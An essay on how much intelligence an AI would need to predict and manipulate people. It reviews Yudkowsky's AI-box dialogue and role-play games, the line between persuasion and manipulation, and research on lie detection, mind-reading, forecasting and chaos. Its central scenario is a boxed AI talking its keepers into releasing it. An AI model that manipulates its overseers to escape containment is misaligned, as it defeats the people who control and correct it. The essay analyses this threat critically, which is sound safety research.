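# How much intelligence it takes to model and manipulate human minds

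## The claim that a moderately superhuman mind would be enough

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often discuss superintelligence, meaning ability far above that of the best humans in nearly every domain. Some of them think one danger begins well below that level. Everyone predicts other people to some extent, as a shopkeeper does when guessing which customer will haggle. These writers think a mind only moderately better than the best humans could predict people accurately enough to steer them through conversation alone.

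Plans for controlling a powerful AI system usually leave some decisions to people, such as an operator who can shut the system down or a committee that decides when to release it. If a moderately superhuman system can persuade those people to change their decisions, technical barriers protect less than they seem to. The level of intelligence this requires also affects how much time there is to prepare, since a system slightly above human ability will presumably exist before one far above it.

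### A dialogue about a sealed machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky presented the claim in a short dialogue, *AI-Box Experiments* (2002). He was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety non-profit, and posted the dialogue to Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in radical technological change. One speaker proposes keeping a new AI in sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other replies that this might hold an AI less able than a human, but that a "transhuman" one would persuade its keepers to let it out. He says a mind that "thinks both faster and better than a human" can "probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". The first speaker answers that he can always say no and cannot imagine any words that would change his mind.

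The next day Yudkowsky (2002) told another member of the list that he was arguing against people who had said they would build an AI and keep it locked up until it convinced them of its good intentions. They had also told him that nothing it said could persuade them against their will. He wanted to show that they were wrong about themselves.

A year earlier, Yudkowsky (2001) had made a more cautious point in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length study of how to design a benevolent AI. He advised designers to assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an advanced system. He called this assumption "conservative" in the engineering sense, as when the builder of a toll bridge plans for ten times the expected traffic. Planning that way can be prudent even for something that will probably never happen. The speaker in the dialogue goes further and makes a prediction, qualified by "probably",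 that needs evidence.

### How far above human "transhuman" is

The word "transhuman" came from transhumanism, a movement that hoped to improve the human body and mind through technology. Transhumanists used it for a transitional being, more capable than an unaided human but less capable than a "posthuman", whose abilities would far exceed the present human range. Writers on AI adopted the term and usually put superintelligence above it.

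In the glossary of his 2001 book, Yudkowsky defined transhuman ability as "substantially in advance" of human ability and divided it into two levels. A weakly transhuman mind would exceed humans by roughly the margin that separates Einstein from an average person, and a strongly transhuman one would exceed them as a human exceeds a chimpanzee. He defined superintelligence as ability "enormously in advance" of ours, which could mean either human thought running at enormously higher speed or a difference in kind. He used the chimpanzee comparison for the difference in kind too, so the transhuman and superintelligent categories overlap. He also repeated a suggestion, whose origin he could not recall, that a transhuman mind would have perhaps three or four times a human's computing or cognitive capacity and a superintelligence perhaps a hundred or a thousand times as much. Nobody knows how to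 convert such ratios into skill at reading people.

The claim is interesting mainly on the low reading, where transhuman intelligence means intelligence moderately above that of the best humans but short of superintelligence. Even "weak transhumanity" fits this reading only loosely, because the comparison with Einstein starts from an average person. A mind as far above Einstein as Einstein was above the average would fit better. Yudkowsky did not keep to the low reading himself. In a later essay that looks back on the dialogue, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he wrote that the standard reply to the sealed-box proposal is that "a superintelligence" will simply persuade you to let it out. Many people who doubt the claim about a moderately better mind would accept the one about a superintelligence, so it matters which claim an argument supports.

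A mind could also think faster than a human without thinking much better. In a debate about his ideas on the Extropians list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who popularised the notion of a technological singularity, described what he called "weak superhumanity": a human mind copied into a computer and run at a faster clock rate. He wrote that such minds would not become much greater within themselves, though to the outside world they would be superhuman in a way. In a text conversation, a mind running a thousand times faster than the other person would have almost seventeen hours of its own time to consider a reply that took a minute to arrive. The extra time would help it persuade people if human persuaders fail for lack of time to think, but would hardly help if they fail because they do not know enough about the other person.

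In the 1998 debate, Hal Finney questioned the analogy that we could no more understand a posthuman than an insect can understand us. A butterfly has a crude model of humans, as large animals to avoid, and that model works for the butterfly's purposes. Finney concluded that people could predict some of what a far greater mind would do. The keeper of a boxed machine, for example, can predict that it will ask to be let out. The same reasoning applies to a machine modelling people, which bears on the low reading. To persuade someone, it doesn't need a complete model of them, only the parts relevant to one decision.

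Damien Sullivan argued that superhuman intelligence had already arrived in the form of companies, which make things that no single mind can grasp. If he was right, then advertising agencies and political campaigns are moderately superhuman persuaders, and they have existed for a long time without gaining complete control of anyone's mind. The comparison is imperfect, since a company mostly addresses crowds, and anyone it sends to talk to one person is an ordinary human being. Still, anyone who defends the low threshold needs to explain what a single fast mind would have that a well-funded organisation lacks.

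How much this threshold matters in practice depends on how quickly AI would pass it. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought an extremely rapid rise was most likely, and advised designers to plan for a system that reaches superintelligence within weeks or hours. In that case, the system would be only moderately superhuman so briefly that a threshold at that level would hardly matter. If the rise takes years, a low threshold means that dangerous persuasion could arrive well before most of the other abilities people associate with superintelligence, while the systems still look manageable.

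### The AI-box role-plays

The dialogue ends with an offer to test the matter. Yudkowsky would play the AI in a private chat, the doubter would play the "gatekeeper" with sole power to release it, and they would talk for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay him.

The page where Yudkowsky published the rules records two games from 2002, one in March against Nathan Russell with $10 at stake and one in July against David McFadzean with $20. Both gatekeepers let him out. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he reported three more, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped, so he was let out in three of the five games.

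Under the rules, a release counted only if the gatekeeper really and voluntarily chose it. The gatekeeper could resist by any means, including flat refusal, as long as he kept talking until the minimum time was up. Neither party could reveal more than the outcome without the other's consent. Yudkowsky defended this secrecy on the grounds that critics who read a transcript would say they would never have fallen for that, and that they cannot convince themselves of this while they do not know what happened. This argument has some force against people who are sure they could resist. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether whatever led gatekeepers to release the AI would work on a real operator, or whether it depended on something peculiar to a role-play between two members of a small community.

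Finney (2002) raised a different doubt two days after the announcement. He was impressed, and wrote that he would never have believed that people with seemingly firm commitments could change their minds in two hours. But he wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been, why they wanted to keep the AI in the box, and what they thought would happen if they let it out. He proposed that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public beforehand and suggest reasons for holding firm, and that the organisers publish the transcript. Readers could then judge how strong a conviction the AI player had to overcome.

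Yudkowsky (2002) replied the same day. He corrected the length of the game with McFadzean, which had run to about four hours, and called the proposal "a very interesting point" that he would be sure to suggest the next time. He added it to the page of rules as a reader's recommendation. His account of the three later games does not mention any such interview. He does write that these gatekeepers were just curious and did not seem sincerely convinced that even a transhuman AI could never persuade them.

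On Finney's reasoning, that should have made them easier to persuade, but two of the three held out. Perhaps the money gave them the commitment that conviction did not, since they had to pay if they gave in, while the early gatekeepers lost only a small prize. The difference may also have been chance. If three wins were distributed at random among five games, both early games would be wins 30 per cent of the time. The overall success rate is also uncertain. Three successes in five attempts are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent, and that calculation treats the games as a random sample of encounters, which they were not. Yudkowsky himself described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

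Even taken at face value, the games could not show how much intelligence a persuader needs. They do count against the belief that nothing anybody said could persuade a person who had made up his mind, since three people who had agreed to resist gave way to an ordinary human being. But finding a threshold requires comparing persuaders of different ability, and all five games had the same player at the same human level. That player won three games and lost two. A slightly better persuader might have won all five, or it might have taken a vastly better one, or the last two gatekeepers might have refused anybody.

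The gatekeepers also had less reason to hold firm than a real operator would, because they knew that they were talking to a person and that no machine would actually go free. But a real AI could offer real benefits, which the rules forbade the human player to do, and could keep talking for months.

### Modelling, persuasion and manipulation

To model a person is to hold a representation of their beliefs, wants and habits that predicts what they will think or do. A good model does not by itself give its owner any power. In 2001 Yudkowsky distinguished several ways in which a model can be tied to reality. With a "predictive" tie, the owner can forecast what will happen. With a "decisive" tie, the owner can use those forecasts to choose the best of a few available actions. With a "manipulative" tie, the owner can start from a desired result and work out a series of steps that will bring it about.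 (The term is neutral here and would apply equally to a model of a clock.) Knowing that a friend will refuse to come on holiday is prediction. Picking the one destination out of three that he might accept is somewhat harder. Planning a month of casual remarks that ends with him proposing the trip himself is much harder, because each step depends on how he took the one before. The speaker in the dialogue credits a transhuman mind with this manipulative ability, but most measurements of how well anyone models people concern prediction.

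Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from other kinds of influence, including coercion and exploitation. Coercion uses incentives that a person cannot resist, such as a threat of bodily harm, and exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. A person could, at least in theory, resist persuasion.

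El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish two forms of persuasion. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and heuristics (the shortcuts people use to make decisions), or misrepresents information, in ways likely to undermine the person's own decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils false beliefs, but someone can also manipulate without lying, by playing on another person's feelings. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. An observer who knows only that the client joined the gym cannot tell which form persuaded him.

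If opening a sealed AI's box was a mistake, it doesn't matter for safety whether the operator did it for good or bad reasons, but it may matter a lot for how much intelligence the AI needed. Rational persuasion is limited by the true and relevant reasons available, and no amount of intelligence can produce honest evidence for a falsehood. Manipulation is limited by human psychology, and nobody can infer those limits from the facts of the case. Defenders of the claim therefore usually mean manipulation, at least where the AI's goal is one that people have good reason to refuse. "Taking over" a mind sounds stronger than persuasion or manipulation, since it suggests that the victim could no longer resist.

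### The premises behind the claim

One argument for a low threshold is that the human mind has a limited number of parts that matter for influence, such as fears, loyalties, vanities and habits of inference, and that each responds to events in fairly regular ways. Anyone who knew all the parts and how each responds could plan a conversation as a chess player plans a game. This would require complete knowledge of the parts, an excellent memory and time to think ahead, but not genius. Salespeople, therapists and confidence tricksters each seem to have some of this knowledge already, so a mind that had all of it would have to be better than theirs, though perhaps not enormously better.

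Together with the dialogue, this argument comes down to five premises. Any of them could be false while the others were true.

1. People model one another poorly. The level that people reach, ordinary or expert, is the human baseline. If it is already close to the best that anyone could do, a better mind has little to gain.
2. People are predictable enough for a better modeller to profit. The best result that any predictor could reach with the information available is the ceiling, and the distance between the baseline and the ceiling is the headroom. Poor human performance does not establish that there is any headroom. People are bad at calling coin tosses, and so would a superintelligence be if it could not see the throw.
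3. The knowledge required is finite, and a mind not far above the human level could learn it. This fails if the facts that matter are mostly peculiar to each individual and leave no trace that an outsider could find.
4. Better modelling gives more influence. A person can foresee a refusal with complete confidence and still have nothing to say that would prevent it. In *levels of superpersuasion*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one contributor allows that an AI could convince you in five minutes that two and two make four, but doubts that it could get you to kill your grandmother, because superior intelligence may not make up for a narrow channel.
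5. The influence is large enough to be dangerous. A message that shifts opinion by two points on a hundred-point scale is a long way from one that gets an operator to open the box, though a small shift across millions of voters might matter more than a large one in a single listener.

If *b* is the human baseline on some task of prediction or persuasion, *c* is the ceiling, and *m* is the performance of a mind moderately above the best humans, then the gain from building such a mind is *m* − *b*, which cannot exceed the headroom, *c* − *b*. The claim requires wide headroom, and it also requires *m* to lie a good part of the way from *b* to *c*. If the headroom were enormous but only a superintelligence could cross it, the traditional worry about superintelligence would be well founded, but the claim about a moderately superhuman mind would be false.

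Some danger would remain even if the premises about modelling were false. A system could influence people without understanding any of them, by trying many messages on many people and keeping the ones that worked. El-Sayed and colleagues list features of conversational AI that depend little on its intelligence. It can adjust its approach after each reply, influence someone in small and perhaps unnoticed steps over many exchanges, and hold far more conversations than any human staff could review. A machine no smarter than a good salesman would have all of these advantages. If such a machine proved dangerously persuasive, the cause might be the number and length of its conversations, so its success would be weak evidence that it modelled people better than people do.

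## Measuring how well people read and predict one another

The first premise behind the claim is that people model one another poorly. No single score can show whether this is true, because psychologists measure several different skills under names like "mind-reading", and people do well on some of them. Someone who can see that a colleague is angry may have no idea why, or what she will do about it. A score also means little unless it is compared with what a guesser and the best possible judge would score from the same information. Researchers usually know the score for guessing, but rarely the best possible score.

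### Emotions and thoughts

People recognise posed emotions so well that even a perfect judge could not beat them by very much on standard tests of this skill. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, ran 25 experiments on whether imagining another person's point of view helps people judge that person more accurately. Their control groups, who received no special instructions, provide baseline scores on several standard tests. One test shows photographs of 24 faces, and participants decide whether each person is happy, sad, angry or afraid. A guesser would get 6 right, and the control groups averaged between 18 and 20. A harder test shows only the area around the eyes and offers four words for each of 36 photographs. A guesser would get 9 right, and the control groups averaged about 24 or 25.

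Thoughts are much harder to read. William Ickes and colleagues developed the usual test in the early 1990s. They film two people in conversation, then have one of them watch the recording and write down what he was thinking or feeling at particular moments. The other, the perceiver, also watches it and guesses what the first person wrote. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* points out that the perceiver has to follow a mind as it changes and work out the content of its thoughts, which tests with still photographs don't require. Ickes called this skill empathic accuracy. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* uses "inferential accuracy" instead, because a poker player can use the same skill to take an opponent's money.

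*Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples* shows how the scoring works. Trained raters compared each guess with what the target had written and gave two points for essentially the same content, one for similar content and none for different content. The score is the points earned as a percentage of the points possible. The men scored about 20 per cent when guessing their partners' thoughts. A man with that score might have got one thought in five right and missed the others, or come close on two in five without getting any fully right. The men were happy with their relationships on average, rating them at about 40 on a scale that ends at 45.

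The test has no fixed chance level, because perceivers write freely instead of choosing among options. Anyone who wrote "she is wondering what to say next" at every pause would probably earn a few points. Researchers can estimate a chance score by comparing each answer with what the target wrote about a different moment. The highest achievable score is also uncertain, because answers are scored only against the target's own report, and people forget their thoughts or edit them when reporting them. Even a perfect mind-reader would therefore score below 100.

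Partners may also prefer not to know what the other is thinking. According to *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect*, empathic accuracy takes effort and declines when an accurate reading would threaten the relationship. *Love Lost in Translation* gives the example of someone whose partner is looking at an attractive potential mate. In that situation, reading the partner's thoughts accurately makes couples less close and less stable. Couples may therefore score low partly because they are protecting themselves. A manipulator with no relationship to protect would lack this motive, and might read people more accurately with the same ability.

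### Lies

Lie detection has a clear chance level and a much larger body of evidence. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. In a typical study, 41 judges each heard 16 strangers make one statement lasting a little under a minute. Usually half of the statements were lies, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time. They correctly accepted 61 per cent of the truths but caught only 47 per cent of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

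The result varied little from study to study. Half of the groups scored between 50 and 58 per cent, and the best group reached 73. Judges who saw a silent picture did barely better than chance. Those who heard only a voice or read a transcript did about as well as those who had both picture and sound. People trying to detect lies therefore seem to lose very little accuracy when they have only text, as in Yudkowsky's dialogue.

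*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) gives two possible reasons for the low scores. Judges may rely on the wrong signs, or there may be few good signs to rely on. A more intelligent judge could learn to use better signs, but only if they exist. Judges do hold some doubtful beliefs, and people everywhere think that liars avoid eye contact (Levine, 2018). But when researchers pooled the evidence on 158 possible signs of deception, they found that most had no relation to lying and the rest had only a weak one. The low human score is therefore poor evidence that a more intelligent judge could do much better. For a judge who has only a one-minute recording of a stranger, 54 per cent may not be far below the best possible score.

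### From a score to a gain over guessing

A score of 54 per cent can look like a small success or a large failure, depending on the comparison. Let *t* be the share of statements that are true. If judges accept 61 per cent of truths and catch 47 per cent of lies whatever the mixture, then

accuracy = 0.61*t* + 0.47(1 − *t*).

In the laboratory *t* is usually 0.5, which gives an accuracy of 54 per cent. Judges therefore get about four more statements right per hundred than they would by guessing, which is 8 per cent of the possible improvement over chance.

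Suppose instead that 95 per cent of statements are true, which may be closer to ordinary life. The judges' accuracy rises to about 60 per cent, ten points better than a coin flip. But someone who believed every statement would be right 95 per cent of the time, 35 points better than the judges. Believing everything is more accurate than the judges whenever more than about 55 per cent of statements are true. The judges' accusations would also be very weak evidence of lying, since about 6 per cent of the statements they called lies would be lies, compared with 5 per cent of all statements.

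Bond and DePaulo note that people probably adjust their suspicion to the setting. A judge who expected few lies would make fewer false accusations than the calculation suggests. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) uses their data to examine what the even split between lies and truths implies. Because most people tell the truth most of the time, the habit of believing others is often sensible, even if it looks like a weakness in the laboratory.

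The same difficulty arises in judging a machine. Imagine one that scores 60 per cent on the usual half-and-half test. It beats chance by ten points and the average person by six, but falls 13 points short of the best human group. The share of the headroom it has used, (*m* − *b*)/(*c* − *b*) in the notation of the previous section, depends on the ceiling. If a perfect score is possible, the machine has covered 6 of 46 points, or 13 per cent. If the signs of lying are so weak that no judge could exceed 65 per cent, it has covered 6 of 11 points, or 55 per cent, and even a superintelligence could gain only five more.

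### People one knows

In most of these lie-detection studies, the judges had never met the people they judged. Knowing someone should help, and personality researchers test this by asking acquaintances to rate a person's traits, such as sociability or conscientiousness. The score is usually the correlation between these ratings and another measure of the same person, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds and Prosocial Outcomes* explains that the other measure may be the person's own questionnaire, reports from other people or a further personality test. None of these is perfectly accurate. For example, a man may describe himself as generous when his friends have often seen him avoid paying his share. If the researchers use his questionnaire as the standard, his friends will score worse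 for rating him correctly.

A correlation also misses a consistent tendency to judge too high or too low. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* distinguishes this directional bias from tracking accuracy, which is how closely judgements move with the truth. A wife may rank her husband's hobbies in the right order and still overrate his enthusiasm for all of them. Her ranking might be enough to help her choose his birthday present, but it would not tell her whether he would give up a job for any of the hobbies.

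Opinions and preferences make a cleaner test than traits because people are the best authority on what they themselves think and like. In one experiment by Eyal and colleagues, couples who had been together for eleven years on average guessed how strongly their partners would agree with each of 21 statements, using a seven-point scale. Random guessing would give about 3 exact matches. The control group averaged 4.6 for their partners, about one more than the 3.4 they averaged for strangers they had just met. They believed they had got 13.4 right for their partners and 8.3 for the strangers.

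Counting only exact matches is strict, because a guess of "agree" is wrong when the partner chose "strongly agree". The correlation between guesses and answers was 0.33 for partners and 0.07 for strangers, a larger advantage for partners than exact matches show. In two other experiments, people predicted how much their partners would like activities such as bowling or doing the dishes, and the correlation was about 0.65, so partners apparently know what each other likes to do better than they know each other's views.

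Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Hoch in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had simply given their own. This rule works because spouses tend to agree. It uses no information that the couples lacked, so it is better evidence of room for improvement than a low score would be. It also takes hardly any intelligence, which suggests that some of the improvement would be easy to achieve.

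### Imagining another person's view, and asking for it

Trying to take another person's perspective is the usual advice for understanding them, but it did not make participants more accurate in 24 experiments by Eyal and colleagues. About two thirds of the 336 people to whom the researchers described the tests expected it to improve the scores. The first fifteen experiments used standard tests of reading emotions, smiles and lies, and participants who tried to take the other person's perspective worked more slowly and were slightly less accurate than the control groups. The other nine mostly concerned the preferences and opinions of partners or new acquaintances. In these, participants who tried it did no better on any of three measures of accuracy and slightly worse on one. Instructions to think especially hard, follow intuition or mimic the other person's expression did not help either.

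The last experiment compared imagining a partner's point of view with asking about it. One member of each of 104 couples predicted the other's answers to 20 statements. The control group, which received no advice, got an average of 4.9 exactly right. Those who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life got 3.95. Those who spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements got 8.6, and the correlation between their guesses and the answers was 0.81, compared with 0.50 in the control group. Some participants could ask about only half of the statements, and they improved only on that half. The survey's designers had chosen statements whose answers were largely unrelated to one another, so learning one answer gave little help in predicting the others.

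Thinking more about the same facts did not help these people, but learning new facts helped a great deal. This weakens the argument that a mind running at high speed would read people better just by having longer to think, though it does not refute it, since a different mind might make better use of the facts than a spouse taking notes does. The result also suggests that a system in conversation with someone can easily improve its model of them by asking questions. This requires no superhuman ability, and the person can refuse to answer or lie.

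Across all the groups in this last experiment, participants believed they had got 13.7 of the 20 answers right, when they had got 6.2. Those who had asked about every statement were hardly more confident than those who had asked nothing, and *Through a looking glass darkly* concludes that people are largely unable to detect when they are using an effective method. On the tests with faces and eyes, where participants did well, most groups slightly underestimated their scores, but in the lie-detection test they expected 6.4 correct answers out of ten and got 4.9. People seem most overconfident where they have the least skill or know the other person best, so an operator's certainty that he would see through a machine is weak evidence that he would.

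The scores vary widely with the task:

| Task | What counts as correct | Chance | Human score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in a photographed face | The right one of four emotions | 25% | 76–82% | Eyal and colleagues |
| State of mind from the eyes alone | The right one of four words | 25% | 66–71% | Eyal and colleagues |
| Genuine or fake smile | The right one of two labels | 50% | 62–69% | Eyal and colleagues |
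| Lie or truth from a stranger | The right one of two labels | 50% | 54% | Bond and DePaulo |
| Partner's opinion | The exact point on a seven-point scale | about 14% | 22–25% | Eyal and colleagues |
| Partner's passing thoughts (men only) | Raters' points for similar content | not fixed | 20% | *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples* |

### Forecasting groups

Some kinds of influence need no model of any individual. Someone who sends one message to a million people only has to predict their average response, in which individual quirks largely cancel out. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) tested how well people make such forecasts. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. The workers were in 18 groups, whose instructions differed in essentially one paragraph. Some paragraphs offered money, and others used psychological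 motives such as comparison with other workers. The researchers gave 208 academics the results for three of the groups and asked them to forecast the other 15.

The average of the academics' forecasts correlated at 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual forecasts. When DellaVigna and Pope looked only at how forecasters ranked the treatments, the typical individual's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true order, while rankings based on group averages reached about 0.8.

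Averaging works because it reduces the errors that forecasters don't share. Suppose each forecast equals the truth plus an error that everyone shares and a private error with variance *σ*². In the average of *N* independent forecasts, the private part has variance *σ*²/*N*, so averaging five forecasts removes four fifths of that variance. The shared error stays the same however many forecasts are averaged. In a companion paper, *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) report a mistake that averaging could reduce but not eliminate. A sizeable share of the experts expected payment to undermine people's own motivation to work, an effect called "crowd-out", but the experiment did not support this prediction.

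Expertise mattered less than the academics expected. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and having worked on a particular topic did not help. Students and online workers made larger errors than the academics when estimating the amount of effort, but they ranked the treatments just as well. The online workers' averaged ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true order, compared with 0.83 for the academics. A persuader choosing the best of fifteen messages needs the ranking, so a crowd of amateurs might be as useful as a panel of professors.

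The key-pressing task was artificial, and the forecasters spent only a few minutes on it. DellaVigna and Pope suggest that experts might have more of an advantage where economic or institutional details matter, as in health insurance. Still, the experiment shows that a forecaster can beat almost every individual expert without any new insight into human nature, since a machine that merely reproduced the experts' average forecast would have done so. But a political campaign can get the same benefit by polling its staff, so such a machine would be superhuman only compared with people working alone.

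### Which humans to compare with

A machine can outperform the average person without outperforming every person, and arguments about superhuman persuasion usually compare the machine with a gifted professional. In lie detection, though, professionals are no better than anyone else. Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies in which people with relevant experience, such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists, assessed the same statements as people without it, and the two groups were equally accurate. Across the wider literature, professionals were somewhat less inclined to believe what they heard, which leads to fewer missed lies but more true statements judged false.

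Researchers disagree about whether a few people are exceptionally good at detecting lies. *Lie defectives*, in Science News, reports that Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman think some psychotherapists readily spot lies about feelings and some police officers readily spot lies about crimes. Bond and DePaulo argue that most of the outstanding scores come from luck on short tests. Suppose that 41 judges each have a 54 per cent chance of being right about any statement. On a test of 16 statements, each judge has about a 7 per cent chance of getting 12 or more right, so about three of the 41 would be expected to score 75 per cent or better by luck. Those three would seem gifted, but each would probably score lower on a second test.

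The evidence for gifted forecasters is stronger, because DellaVigna and Pope tested their candidates on fresh questions. They used signs such as effort, confidence and accuracy on some treatments to predict who would do well on others. The top fifth of undergraduates and doctoral students, chosen this way, beat the academic experts by 15 per cent, a useful margin but smaller than the gain from pooling many forecasts.

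Bond and DePaulo's 54 per cent figure excludes studies in which judges received training, so it doesn't measure how much training might raise the human baseline. Years of practice evidently do little to improve lie detection. Ekman lists poor feedback among the reasons for the failure, because a detective seldom learns which of the statements he believed were false. More information about the person helps. In experiments that made the comparison directly, judges who had already seen the speaker were right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for judges who had not.

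People differ little in how well they detect lies, which is a problem for the idea of a "moderately superhuman" mind. If the best judges are barely better than average, a mind moderately better than them would also be only moderately better than an ordinary person, and still not much better than guessing. Its advantage would be larger in forecasting, where people differ more. On the low reading of "transhuman", a system could therefore surpass the best humans at predicting crowds but gain little at detecting lies.

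### Why people may be harder to beat than the scores suggest

The low scores seem to conflict with daily life, in which people arrange meetings, share roads and run households with few failures. In *Be Mindwise*, Epley writes that cooperative society would be "barely imaginable" without the ability to read other minds, though that ability is far from perfect. Farnam Street, summarising his work, quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor: "Commonsense psychology works so well, it disappears." People notice the rare misunderstanding more than the thousands of predictions that came true.

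Many of those predictions need little insight into anyone's mind. A friend turns up for lunch because he said he would, and a driver stops at a red light because the law requires it. Where conventions and promises make people predictable, humans already predict each other nearly as well as possible, so a machine can add almost nothing. The claim about a transhuman mind concerns decisions that convention does not settle, or that the persuader wants someone to make against convention. Success in everyday coordination is weaker evidence about those decisions.

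Laboratory tasks also take away the time and information that people normally use to detect lies. Bond and DePaulo make this criticism of their own field, where judges must decide on the spot, without knowing the speaker's motives or gathering further information. When people describe how they discovered a real lie, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or other people. A keeper who can check records and talk to colleagues is therefore harder to deceive than the judge in a one-minute experiment, and the 54 per cent figure does not apply to him.

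Evolution gives a more general reason to expect people to be good at reading one another. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky writes that natural selection favoured intelligence because it allows an organism to model, predict and manipulate reality, including the minds of other humans. Eyal and colleagues cite research suggesting that the human neocortex grew so large to meet the demands of life in large social groups, and evidence that two-year-old children already understand other minds better than chimpanzees do. If selection worked on this ability for a very long time, it should already have made most of the easy improvements. People can also learn something about other minds by consulting their own, which is why guessing that a spouse shares one's opinions works as well as it does. A machine would have to learn the same things by observing people.

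In the same work, Yudkowsky writes that "evolution often finds good ways, but rarely the best ways", and he does not infer that the result is close to perfect. He describes human minds as adapted to the life of hunter-gatherers and built from slow neurons. Selection also favours accuracy only where it helps survival and reproduction. If couples stay together by overlooking each other's passing attractions, selection may have favoured some blindness to them. The argument from evolution is most convincing for tasks our ancestors faced constantly, such as reading an angry face, and people do score well on those. Individuals do rather badly at ranking fifteen incentive schemes for thousands of strangers, a task our ancestors never faced.

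Natural selection acted on people's ability to hide their thoughts as well as on their ability to read others. Bond and DePaulo suggest that liars and lie detectors may have reached an equilibrium. If detectors were much better, few people would try to lie, and if liars were much better, fewer people would tell the truth. On this view, detectors could score near chance even if both sides were highly skilled, just as two evenly matched chess masters each win about half of their decisive games. A machine would not share the human detector's limits, but it would still face people who are practised at hiding what they think.

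## Estimating how predictable people are

People's low scores at reading thoughts and catching lies could mean that people are bad at a learnable task, or that the task limits accuracy so much that even a superintelligence would do little better.

Differences between professions leave the same doubt. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of occupations in which experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, grain inspectors and chess masters do well. Clinical psychologists, parole officers, personnel selectors and court judges do badly, and most of the other occupations on the bad list also involve judging people. Shanteau attributes the difference to feedback, and Ekman also blames a lack of feedback for poor lie detection. A weather forecaster soon learns whether a prediction came true,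 but a parole officer never finds out what the prisoners he refused would have done. If that is the whole explanation, a machine trained on good records could do much better than the parole officer. But these experts may also do badly because people are harder to predict than weather or grain.

### The argument from chaos

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), an essay by Heninger and Johnson for the research group AI Impacts, argues that greater intelligence would bring little improvement on some tasks. People already do some of these tasks almost perfectly, and others are too hard for any mind to do well. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) illustrates this with games. Almost every child learns to force a draw at noughts and crosses, so a machine has no room to improve on human play. Chess left plenty of room for improvement, and machines have been ahead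 of the best humans since 1997. At pinball, neither a person nor a machine can plan a shot more than a few bounces ahead, because the ball's motion is chaotic.

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially. Suppose the uncertainty starts at size *ε* and doubles every *d* seconds. A forecast becomes useless when the uncertainty reaches some larger size *Δ*, which happens after

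*T* = *d* log₂(*Δ*/*ε*).

Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely lengthens the forecast *T* by only about ten of the error's doubling times, however long the forecast was before. Heninger and Johnson's main example is the weather. Beyond about ten days, the best simulations are less accurate than historical averages for the same place. A cleverer forecaster could not fix this, because he would still lack information about the starting conditions, and some of the uncertainty at the scale of atoms is physically impossible to remove.

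The next step in the argument is that brains contain chaotic processes. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects the evidence, which is strongest for small parts of the nervous system. Neurons in a rabbit's olfactory bulb normally fire chaotically, but settle into a regular rhythm when the rabbit smells something it has learned to recognise. The evidence for the whole brain is ambiguous, and researchers who record electrical activity through the scalp disagree about whether normal activity is chaotic or just noisy. Epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, and uncertainty about the brain's activity during them doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement in measurement would extend a forecast by three to five seconds. *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024), from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, describes an analysis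 suggesting that chaos helps brains calculate probabilities.

Heninger and Johnson conclude that some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable at any level of intelligence, which might make people harder to manipulate. For example, a manipulator might copy the listener's brain into a computer, try thousands of sentences on the copy and use the one that works best. But where the brain is chaotic, the copy would stop matching the original within about a second. AI Impacts therefore expects that the best achievable models of people are rules of thumb, and that the limit on persuasion may be fairly low. It proposes checking this against the most successful cases of humans brainwashing each other, but had not done so at the time of writing.

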